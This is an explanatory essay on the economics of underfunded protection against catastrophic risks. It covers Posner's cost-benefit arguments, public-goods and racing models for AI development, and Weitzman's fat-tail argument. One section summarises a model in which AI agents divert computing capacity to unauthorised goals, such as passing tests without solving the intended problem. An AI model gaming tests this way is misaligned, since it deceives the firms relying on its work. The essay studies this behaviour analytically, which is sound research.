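# Economic reasons catastrophic technology risks are underfunded

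## What it means to underfund protection against catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a small or unknown chance of an event that would kill a great many people or end civilisation. Common examples are large asteroids, engineered diseases, nuclear war and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since the early 2000s, some economists and legal scholars have argued that societies spend too little on preventing such events. Richard Posner, an American judge, made this case in a 2004 book, and the economist Martin Weitzman later added a mathematical argument that very unlikely outcomes can make up a large part of the average loss.

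The literature gives four main reasons for the shortfall. Everyone benefits from the protection whether or not they helped pay for it, so each party has a reason to wait for the others. People will pay little more to prevent a huge disaster than a modest one. Politicians look only a few years ahead. Insurers cannot cover the worst losses, so nobody pays a premium that rises with the danger they create.

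### A test for underfunding

Protection is underfunded when one more dollar spent on prevention would reduce expected loss by more than a dollar. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an industrial accident would do $1 trillion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. An inspection programme costing $50 million a year would lower the chance to 9 in 10,000, which cuts the expected loss by $100 million a year, so the programme is worth funding. Doubling it would lower the chance only to 8.7 in 10,000, saving another $30 million for another $50 million, so society should not double it. Society would then spend a twentieth of the expected loss, or 0.005% of the possible loss, and the smallness of these fractions is not evidence of underfunding.

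Whether protection against a catastrophe is underfunded depends on how much the next dollar would achieve. In *The Big One*, a long review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) gives two extreme cases. The right budget for even a terrible risk is zero if no available measure can reduce it. The budget should also be small when a cheap measure would remove a risk entirely, even if the expected loss without that measure is large.

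For the cases in between, let E be yearly spending, P the yearly probability of catastrophe that remains at that level of spending, and L the loss. Society bears E plus the expected loss, P × L, each year. That total is lowest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Parson shows that if a 1% rise in spending always lowers the probability by a%, the best budget is E = a × P × L. Spending should therefore equal the expected loss only when a is 1. If money does little to reduce the danger and a is 0.1, the best budget is a tenth of the expected loss.

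Doing nothing about a catastrophic risk is sometimes the right choice. Posner (2011), in *The Japanese Catastrophe*, imagined an earthquake that would cost Japan $100 billion and has a 1% chance of striking each year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so measures that cost that much or more are not worth taking, however well they work. Posner's *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) applies the same comparison of yearly costs with yearly expected losses to tsunamis. A wave that kills 250,000 people once a century kills 2,500 a year on average. At that rate, warning systems and public education are easily worth their cost. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would probably cost more than it is worth. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, likewise aim to reduce risks to efficient levels rather than eliminate them.

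### Five terms from economics

Safety from catastrophe has no market price, so economists value it by *willingness to pay*, the most that a person or a society would give up for a given reduction in risk. If a household would pay up to $200 a year to halve its risk of flooding, its willingness to pay for that reduction is $200 a year.

The *value of a statistical life* is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. If people will pay $7,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $7 million. This describes how people trade money for small changes in risk, so it doesn't imply that a person would accept $7 million to be killed.

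The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits relative to present ones. At 5% a year, $1 spent today has to prevent $131 of damage a century from now to break even, compared with only $2.70 at 1%. The effect is much larger over longer periods. In *Anti-Prognostication*, another review of the book, Stone (2005) cites Posner's example, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that at 5% one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

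A *public good* benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) uses asteroid defence as a teaching example. Whoever deflects the asteroid cannot leave non-payers unprotected, and one person's safety does not reduce another's.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. A coal-burning power station warms the climate for everybody, but its owner has little financial reason to cut emissions unless the government taxes them.

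### Posner's *Catastrophe*

Posner brought these ideas together in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He was a federal appeals judge for 36 years and a leading figure in law and economics, which uses economic theory to study legal rules.

He sorted catastrophic risks into four kinds and studied one example of each closely: natural disasters (asteroid impacts), scientific accidents (a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator), unintended side effects of human activity (abrupt climate change) and deliberate attacks (bioterrorism). He set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they were decades of research away. Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, regretted the omission.

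Posner's main tool was a shortcut he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided yearly spending on a risk by the loss it threatens, which gives the annual probability at which spending would equal the expected loss. He concluded that society should spend more if the true probability looks far higher. For bioterrorism, he assumed an attack that kills 100 million Americans, valued each life at $7 million, and rounded the total up to $1 quadrillion to account for other harm. The federal government was spending about $2 billion a year on defence against such attacks. This implies a probability of 1 in 500,000 a year, and Posner thought the real one was much higher. He did the same calculation for asteroids and again concluded that society should spend more.

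Parson objects that the shortcut compares totals when the test concerns the next dollar. This is correct, but it matters less when the gap between the totals is wide. Parson guesses that the probability of a catastrophic biological attack is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year. Even with the lowest figure, Parson's formula makes $2 billion the right budget only if biodefence money is close to useless, with a 1% rise in spending lowering the probability by 0.02%.

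Another criticism is that Posner counted too little as spending on protection. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* gives a critic's case for adding military and intelligence operations against terrorists, medical research, and communications networks that could carry a warning. The critic guessed that a full count would imply a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. On Posner's loss figure, that means counting between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year as protection against bioterrorism, when the whole federal research and development budget was about $120 billion. The guess looks far too generous, but the principle of counting all relevant spending is sound, and it matters for climate change. Parson found that Posner had left out about $3 billion a year of American spending on climate technology and had made an arithmetic error of a factor of ten. Correcting both errors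 and moving the catastrophe a few decades into the future gave an implied probability of about 1 in 10,000 a year. That is within the range of expert estimates, so spending might have been about right.

The case for running the particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State depended on a guessed probability. Some physicists had considered whether its collisions could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched and crush the Earth into a ball about 100 metres across. Posner put the collider's benefits at $2.1 billion over ten years and its costs at $1.7 billion, a net gain of $400 million. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of disaster and valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. This added about $500 million of expected loss, so the collider's total costs exceeded its benefits by $100 million.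 Parson repeated the calculation with an upper limit of 1 in 500 million a year, from a team at CERN, the European physics laboratory. This reduced the expected loss to $10 million, and the collider's benefits then exceeded its costs.

Posner reached the $600 trillion by multiplying 12 billion lives (the population at the time, doubled to allow for future generations) by only $50,000 each, arguing that people hardly care about risks smaller than one in a million. Parson calls this valuation the strangest proposal in the book. People pay less to avoid a smaller risk, but Posner had cut the price per unit of risk without good evidence. More usual values would multiply the loss by 40 to 100, raising Parson's $10 million to $400 million or more and again leaving the collider with no net gain.

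### Posner's reasons and remedies

Posner grouped the causes of neglect as cultural, psychological and economic, and summarized them for newspaper readers in Project Syndicate's *coping with catastrophic risks*. Politicians with limited terms discount disasters that will probably strike after they leave office. A disaster with a 1% yearly chance, for example, has a 95% chance of not happening within five years. Officials have so much to deal with that they ignore risks below a high threshold. Small and poor countries wait for rich ones to pay for shared protection, and rich countries hold back to avoid rewarding them for waiting. Some governments are too weak or corrupt to act. People everywhere also tend to dismiss low probabilities, so precautions lack political support.

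The book adds some less familiar causes, which Stone describes. People who have gained a great deal from science are reluctant to think about its dangers, and false prophecies of doom make them stop listening. The people who assess a danger may also have a stake in the answer. For example, Brookhaven chose the four physicists who first judged its collider safe, and Posner thought all four stood to gain from the collider's success. Posner's Project Syndicate list does not include insurance, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser give it a larger role, along with liability and taxes on risk.

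He mostly proposed new institutions. He wanted a federal centre to assess catastrophic risks and a science court where judges with some scientific training would decide cases without juries. He also proposed an international environmental agency under the United Nations and a tax on greenhouse gas emissions, which would make polluters bear an external cost. Against bioterrorism, he would have accepted stronger police powers and limits on scientific freedom. Peter objects that most of these proposals leave the bad incentives unchanged. That seems fair for the science court, which would not make politicians plan further ahead, but less fair for the emissions tax.

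### How reviewers received the argument

Posner persuaded Parson that the four risks are real, that they receive too little attention, and that there is a good case for doing more about them. But Parson judged the common method "so rough as to be nearly useless", and noticed that Posner dropped it whenever it became awkward. Parson thought cost-benefit analysis could work for asteroids and climate change, where the problem is buying safety at a reasonable price. In his view, accelerators and bioterrorism raise a different kind of choice, about how far a society values knowledge or liberty, and adding up what individuals would pay is a poor way to make it. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in The New York Review of Books, was harsher about the numbers and mocked page after page of sums that begin with "suppose".

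Slate's review *Risky Business* criticized Posner on political grounds. It argued that citizens differ in what they fear, with some minding the probability and others the severity or the danger to children, and that only political negotiation can settle such differences. It said Posner had contempt for democratic politics and was "addicted to the rule of experts".

Posner has a partial defence against this charge. He distrusted the experts closest to the danger, and wrote in *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, the book's fourth chapter, that protective measures "cannot be left to scientists". Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies risk, noted in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005) that Posner used economics to inform decisions, not to dictate them. Negotiation among today's voters also excludes foreigners and people not yet born, who would bear much of the loss. But a science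 court would still replace one set of experts with another, and Peter expected it to favour researchers. Posner also did not explain how citizens who disagreed with his trade-off between liberty and security would be heard.

### How much to spend, and why societies spend less

As Fischhoff pointed out, if nobody knows how large these risks are, nobody can know that society does too little about them. This is the weakest point in the argument that they are underfunded. Free riding and short political horizons are reasons to expect a shortfall, but a person could accept all such reasons and still think that the budget for a particular risk is large enough. Deciding how much to spend requires estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, the loss it would cause and the effect of the next dollar spent. Explaining why a society spends less than that is a separate task, which requires evidence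 about how voters, governments, companies and insurers behave.

The explanations also have to account for increases in spending. *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, Posner's second chapter, puts American spending on defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism at $571 million in 2002, including a supplement, and more than $2 billion in 2003. The increase followed the 2001 terrorist attacks on the United States, while protection remained a public good and elections were as frequent as before. Parson notes that people tend to overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, so the psychology that Posner blamed for neglect can also increase spending.

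## Economic models of shared protection and shifted costs

When people decide separately how much to pay for a public good, they usually buy too little of it. Economists derive this by comparing the next dollar's value to everyone with its value to whoever spends it.

Let L be the loss a catastrophe would cause worldwide, and let d be the amount by which the next dollar of prevention lowers its yearly probability. The world's budget is best when that dollar reduces expected loss by exactly a dollar, so d × L = 1. Because L is the sum of every country's loss, d × L is the sum of their marginal benefits, and 1 is the marginal cost. A country acting alone counts only its own loss, Lᵢ, and stops spending when d × Lᵢ = 1. Since Lᵢ is smaller than L, the country stops while another dollar would still save the world more than a dollar of expected loss.

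The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly returns diminish. If a 1% rise in spending always lowers the probability by 1% (Parson's formula with a equal to 1), a country that bears a quarter of the loss would spend half of what is best for the world. Four such countries would together spend the same amount, because once the total reaches that level, another dollar is not worth it to any of them, regardless of who paid for the earlier ones.

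### Why a country may refuse, or pay alone

Many protective measures come as a single project. Suppose one costs $40 billion and cuts the chance of a $100 trillion world loss by 0.1 percentage points. The world's expected gain is $100 billion, so the project should go ahead. A country that bears a quarter of the loss expects to gain only $25 billion, so it refuses to pay for the project alone. A firm that bears 0.5% of the loss expects to gain only $0.5 billion.

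| Who decides | Share of the loss | Gain if the chance falls by 0.1 points | Gain if the chance falls by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | 100% | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| A large country | 25% | $25 billion | $250 billion |
| A firm | 0.5% | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |

Two such countries could split the cost, each paying $20 billion to gain $25 billion. Neither would then want to withdraw, because the project would collapse without its share. But if there are four such countries, each would rather be one of the two that pay nothing and still gain $25 billion.

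If the same project cuts the chance by a full percentage point, the country gains $250 billion, so it pays the whole $40 billion itself even though three quarters of the benefit goes to foreigners. Any country that bears more than 4% of the loss would do the same, whereas the weaker project needed one that bears more than 40%. Several countries may still delay, each hoping that another will pay first.

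### Best efforts, total efforts and weakest links

In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Columbia University economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by how individual efforts combine. Deflecting an asteroid takes a "single best effort", so one capable country can protect everyone. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, and each has a reason to leave emissions cuts to others. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest participant. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would have survived if health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. In the early 1980s, the economist Jack Hirshleifer had similarly distinguished "summation" from "best-shot" goods. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that theory predicts free riding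 in the summation case.

Barrett is confident that someone would pay to deflect an asteroid, but his example is certain to hit in 25 years. Deflecting it would prevent the entire loss, which is $25 trillion for the large country in the table. The $40 billion project is also a best-effort good, so one country could protect the world by paying for it, but no country has enough reason to do so when the project cuts the chance of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points. Barrett can therefore be right about a known asteroid while Posner is right that societies spend too little on looking for unknown ones.

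Uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe also weakens cooperation when success depends on total effort. If countries knew exactly how much pollution would trigger a catastrophe, and had agreed to stop just short of it, any country that broke its promise would bring the disaster on itself. When the threshold is uncertain, each country's extra pollution only raises the risk slightly. *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2012) describes how countries then agree on a weak target, pledge less than it requires, and do less than they pledged. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) identifies conditions in which rational players make a catastrophe certain even though they would all be better off avoiding it. Researchers have tested such predictions in laboratory games.

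Barrett's full classification, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, has two more types. "Mutual restraint" goods, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons, require countries to refrain from doing something, while "coordination" goods, such as common technical standards, require them all to do the same thing. AI Impacts applies the classification to a future in which governments develop superintelligent AI. It classes research on controlling such systems as a best-effort good, and expects governments to make a substantial attempt at it if they are not racing each other. It classes the harder task of stopping any country from seizing the benefits for itself as a mutual restraint good.

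Slower development is also a case of mutual restraint, because one country's delay achieves little if another goes ahead. Keeping a dangerous pathogen or AI system inside the laboratory is a weakest-link good, like securing nuclear materials in Barrett's table. If a pathogen escapes, suppressing the outbreak at its source can again be a best-effort task. Safety research also changes type, because one team can discover a method for everyone, but protection may then depend on whether the least careful developer uses it.

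### Costs that fall on other people

Developers can create new dangers as well as reduce existing ones. Suppose an AI company could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a system early, but doing so would raise the chance of the $100 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points. The release would add $100 billion to the world's expected losses. If the company and its owners bear 0.5% of that, they expect to gain $2 billion and lose $0.5 billion, so they release the system. Limited liability can reduce their share of the losses further.

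In theory, a charge equal to the other $99.5 billion would correct the decision, but safety is hard to observe. Zeckhauser (1996), in *The Economics of Catastrophes*, gives the example of an employer who runs a 1 in 1,000 risk that should have been 1 in 10,000. An accident is unlikely either way, so the employer is more likely to get away with this than with bad working conditions, which people can see every day. Governments respond to incentives in the same way. American agencies that built nuclear weapons ignored the future cost of cleaning up their waste, which Zeckhauser put at more than $100 billion.

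Zeckhauser also discusses catastrophes to which many people each contribute a little, such as the AIDS epidemic. He calls economists' common proposal, charging each person for the harm they impose on others, "far too pat" for such cases. Charging for harm is more practical when a few large companies create most of the danger, although the regulator still has to estimate how much each release adds to the risk.

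More companies may impose risks on others as AI spreads. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which AI makes tasks cheap to carry out, but checking the results still requires slow, expensive human work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) A firm that skips the checks keeps the savings, while other people bear part of the losses from hidden errors. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification tools and data as public goods. Their result depends on checking staying expensive, because firms would save less by skipping checks if automated ones became cheap and reliable. They doubt that AI can take over the checking, because systems with the same blind spots would miss the same errors.

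### Safety research that helps rivals

A company that pays for safety research may also be unable to keep the benefits to itself. Suppose a new testing method costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five AI companies $60 million. Together they would save $300 million, but no single company would pay for the method if its rivals could copy it for free. If each contributed $20 million, each would have a net gain of $40 million.

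*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because it has large upfront costs and its results spread easily. The paper supports public grants, the usual remedy. It also suggests that a government could require AI companies to buy insurance from a jointly owned insurer, which would in effect enrol them in a joint research venture.

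The spillover argument is weaker when a rival's accident would hurt everyone, because a company that has found a way to prevent such an accident has good reason to give it away. Spillovers still discourage the company from paying for the research, especially if the discovery also helps rivals build better products. The argument is also weaker for work that improves a company's own product in ways others can't easily copy.

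*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leads companies to move people and AI systems from safety research to improving capabilities. A race also leaves less time to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives.

### Why racing teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

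A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its AI is now ε more likely to fail. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(e × n), capped at 1.

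With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, both choose total safety and the chance falls to zero. The teams in the dangerous races harm themselves, because if all of them chose total safety, each would have the same chance of winning as before and nobody would cause a disaster.

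Information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. Weak teams take risks to catch up when capabilities are private, while the leader takes risks when capabilities are public and the second team is close behind. Adding teams can reduce the danger if capabilities are private and μ is high, because the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

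These results assume that more safety always slows a team down and that the teams cannot make agreements. In the no-information case, the race becomes safe once skill matters enough, which happens when μ reaches e × n. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in an unpublished note, *AI races*, that companies are unlikely to end up at very low safety because they would all prefer other arrangements, such as choosing at random who drops out or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research. This is a fair objection, but it assumes that the companies can hold each other to the deal.

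*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm leaving the race still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay and try to win.

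More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can also make it safer when there are few competitors. Restricting computing power in a concentrated market could therefore make AGI less safe. A firm can improve the outcome by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too.

### When the catastrophe also hits the racers

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026, first released December 2025) argues that even a large danger may not stop a race in which the racers themselves would suffer. Tan calls the range of conditions in which the race continues at an expected loss the "suicide region".

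Two countries are close to building AGI worth V. The first to deploy it pays a cost I and, in the basic version, takes the whole prize. The system is safe with probability π. If it fails, each country loses D. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

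Suppose I is $0.9 trillion, π is 90% and D is $90 trillion. A country then prefers leading to following if the prize exceeds $1 trillion. Deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize exceeds $11 trillion, and for the two countries together only if it exceeds $21 trillion. With a $5 trillion prize, a country expects to lose $5.4 trillion if it leads and $9 trillion if it follows, so both try to lead. A larger catastrophe widens the suicide region. Doubling D, for example, raises the leader's break-even point from $11 trillion to $21 trillion but leaves the racing threshold at $1 trillion.

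The result depends on what happens if a country waits. Tan compares leading with following, which assumes that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. If both countries held back, neither would lose anything. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where waiting preserves the peace and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. If waiting had that effect in the example, no country would deploy until the prize reached $11 trillion.

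Small differences in safety also make D matter to the decision again. If holding back gives the rival time to raise its own chance of success from 90% to 95%, the racing threshold rises from $1 trillion to $6 trillion, and it rises further as D grows. In Tan's model, safety improves with time, but the comparison between leader and follower omits this benefit because it holds deployment time fixed.

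Differences in perceived safety can also make the race worse. If each country believes its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 89%, the extra percentage point of safety is worth $0.9 trillion to each. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the racing threshold falls to zero. Tan calls this a "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may be the most eager to deploy first.

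Tan's conclusion that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself is too strong. Tan reasons that the disaster would only change beliefs about D, but it could also lower the countries' estimate of π. The racing threshold depends on the probability of failure even when it doesn't depend on the size of the loss, because a failed system earns no prize. If π fell from 90% to 50%, the threshold would rise from $1 trillion to $1.8 trillion, which is a modest effect.

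The first of Tan's two proposed remedies is a deposit that only the leader can forfeit, so it does not cancel out. Raising the racing threshold to $21 trillion, the level that is best for both countries, would require a deposit of 2D, or $180 trillion, which Tan accepts nobody could post. A $9 trillion deposit would raise the threshold to $2 trillion.

The second is to share the prize. In the example, promising the follower about 48% of it would have the same effect as the full deposit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a related proposal, in which firms commit to donating much of any extremely large profit to good causes. They then have less to lose by coming second. But Tan assumes a race for total dominance, and a winner that powerful could refuse to share.

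In other models, a greater danger can stop a race. Tan describes a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that RAND's players decide before the race begins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes another model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance. They race forever if the risk is low and do not race if it is high. The models differ mainly in whether one racer's restraint can make the outcome safer.

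### Market prices and misaligned AI

A misaligned system can also be costly for the firm that uses it, which gives markets some power to restrain misalignment. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026) uses a model to study the extent of that power. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

In one model, each firm gives its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts an amount b to something unauthorized, such as passing tests without solving the intended problem. It maximizes m × Π(a) + f(b), where Π(a) is the firm's profit and f(b) is the score from the unauthorized task. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing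 for that loss.

Price changes discourage diversion. When agents divert more computing, less is left for useful work, so firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing more profitable at the margin, which draws agents back to it. But diversion also makes the common loss more likely and lowers m, without affecting the score from the unauthorised task. Useful work then counts for less in the agent's objective, which encourages more diversion.

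Either force can dominate. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, agents in the same economy can settle on diverting about 3% or 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do. A third outcome, at 35%, is unstable.

Firms can invest too much in AI because they ignore two effects on others. Their investment raises wages, which encourages agents elsewhere to divert more, and it makes the common loss more likely. In another example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for human welfare. Adding a second industry can reverse this result. If device makers use more AI to produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Software agents then do more useful work, and total diversion can fall. A small charge on AI capacity may therefore help in one industry and do harm in the other. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily substitute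 one product for the other.

In Pinter's model, firms can also pay for verification that makes agents less inclined to divert. They may buy too much of it, because when all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. Without a common risk, it would be better for each firm to spend slightly less. With a common risk, more verification may or may not be worthwhile, but moving a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare. An external risk therefore does not by itself prove that firms spend too little on safety, which is an important qualification to the public-goods argument.

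The market restrains the agent only if the agent's objective includes profit. An agent that maximized only the unauthorised score would divert everything. The feedback from common risk arises because the loss doesn't reduce the score. If the score fell in the same proportion as profits, the feedback would vanish, but firms would still ignore the danger they create for others. If owners could prevent diversion completely, private and social investment would be the same.

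To estimate plausible magnitudes, Pinter asked four AI models to assess a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss. Feedback from the common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. These inputs are guesses, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory. The exercise counts any event that destroys at least 5% of output as a common loss, so it includes disasters far smaller than the end of civilisation.

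## Weitzman's argument from fat-tailed risk

Models of free riding and racing treat the chance of a catastrophe as a known number. Nobody knows that number for dangers outside past experience, so analysts have to choose a probability curve based on little evidence. Weitzman, who wrote mainly about climate change, argued that this choice can determine how much prevention is worth.

Weitzman (2011), in *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared a normal distribution (bell curve) with a power law for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Under a power law, the probability of exceeding a value shrinks as a fixed power of that value. He fitted both curves so that warming has a 50% chance of reaching 3°C and a 15% chance of reaching 4.5°C.

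| Warming of at least | Power law | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 8°C | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

(Weitzman's slides print 0.3% for the normal curve at 8°C, but his formula gives 0.03%.)

Under the power law, doubling the temperature always divides the probability by about eight. Under the normal curve, going from 3°C to 6°C divides it by 26, and going from 6°C to 12°C divides it by tens of millions. A distribution has a *fat tail* when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly enough for them to strongly affect the average, as can happen under a power law. The normal curve has a thin tail. A few dozen observations, nearly all close to the middle, would not show which curve is right.

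Weitzman roughly estimated how much avoiding extreme warming would be worth under each curve. He treated warming of 10°C as the death of the planet and assumed that people value their lives at 200 years of income, so removing a 1% risk is worth two years of income. If greenhouse gases reached 700 parts per million, two and a half times the pre-industrial level, avoiding the risk would be worth 6.4 years of income under the power law and about two months of income under the normal curve. At 600 parts per million, it would be worth 3.8 years under the power law and practically nothing under the normal curve. Weitzman called these exercises "a bit wild". Leaving out the centuries that such warming would take makes the estimates too high, while treating the end of humanity as no worse than the separate deaths of its members may make them too low.

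### The dismal theorem, step by step

The lecture does not explain why anyone should expect a fat tail. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) gave a general reason to expect one and used it to derive a result he named the dismal theorem.

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries away. Consumption, after subtracting climate damage, is set to 1 today and is C in the future. Its growth is Y = ln C, so Y = 0 means no change and Y = −4.6 means a fall to 1% of today's level.

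An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have little. Weitzman uses a standard formula in which this value, the *marginal utility* of consumption, is C^−η, where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. A common estimate of η is 2. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to a society whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to one with 1% left. The value rises without limit as C approaches zero.

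The model asks how much people today would give up to guarantee their successors one more unit. The answer, E[M], is the average of that marginal utility over all possible futures, multiplied by a discount factor β:

E[M] = β × E[C^−η] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

If Y follows a normal curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the answer is finite:

E[M] = β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

But nobody knows s, which sets how widely outcomes spread. People have to infer it from n observations and their prior beliefs. Weitzman represents those beliefs by a weight proportional to s^−k, which doesn't rule out any value of s. A larger k means more confidence that the spread is small.

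A forecast of Y must then average over normal curves of every width, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence. Very wide curves always keep some weight, which makes extreme outcomes more likely. The result is a Student-t distribution, which statisticians use when estimating a spread from a small sample. It resembles a bell curve in the middle, but far from the centre its density falls only as |Y|^−(n+k).

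E[M] is the sum of marginal utility multiplied by probability. As Y falls, probability shrinks as a power of |Y| while marginal utility grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so E[M] is infinite.

For example, suppose η = 2 and n + k = 10, with the curve centred on zero. Between Y = −2 and Y = −3, the tail shrinks by a factor of about 58 and marginal utility grows by a factor of 7.4, so the worse outcome counts for less. Between Y = −10 and Y = −11, the tail shrinks by a factor of only 2.6 while marginal utility again grows by a factor of 7.4, so the worse outcome counts for more. The turning point is at about Y = −5, where consumption is 0.7% of today's. More evidence moves it further out, to Y = −50 when n + k = 100, but no finite amount of evidence removes it.

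The normal curve is the simplest case, but Weitzman shows that the same result holds for a wide range of starting distributions and for any utility function that keeps some aversion to risk as consumption nears zero. He concludes that vague probabilities of disaster deserve more weight than precise ones, whereas analysts often ignore them because they are vague.

### The floor under consumption

No society can pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman adds a floor, D, below which everyone dies. He derives it from the value of a statistical life. Let λ be that value divided by a person's yearly consumption. The floor is then:

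D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

For η = 2, the floor simplifies to 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Studies of individual risks suggest that λ is about 100, which puts the floor at about 1%. Weitzman thinks λ must be much larger for civilisation, or for life on Earth. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%.

With λ at 1,000 and η at 2, he calculates that a society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. His formulas imply a share of qλ/(1 + qλ), where q is the probability of the catastrophe. The share falls to 33% if λ is 100 and rises to 98% if λ is 10,000. Nobody has measured λ for a civilisation, so the calculation supports anything from a third of consumption to nearly all of it.

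Other models with a floor on consumption give a similar spread of results. *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics by Conte and Kelly (2021), describes a model by Newbold and Daigneault. In that model, preventing all warming is worth 10% of consumption a year if the floor is 0.5% of current consumption, and 99% if the floor is one ten-millionth of it.

### Nordhaus on the narrow conditions

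The economist William Nordhaus thought that tails often matter, but seldom in the extreme way Weitzman's theorem requires. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) illustrates this with a rule on how far to build from an earthquake fault. Planning for the worst earthquake in a century might require 100 metres. If the required distance increases for ever rarer earthquakes but eventually levels off, the tail matters, and analysts can still find a best policy. In the case the theorem describes, the distance keeps rising, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and no best policy exists.

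That happens only if utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero and the tail is so fat that the shrinking probability of larger losses doesn't offset the fall in utility. Nordhaus finds the first condition unrealistic. A society that met it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when removing them would cost too much.

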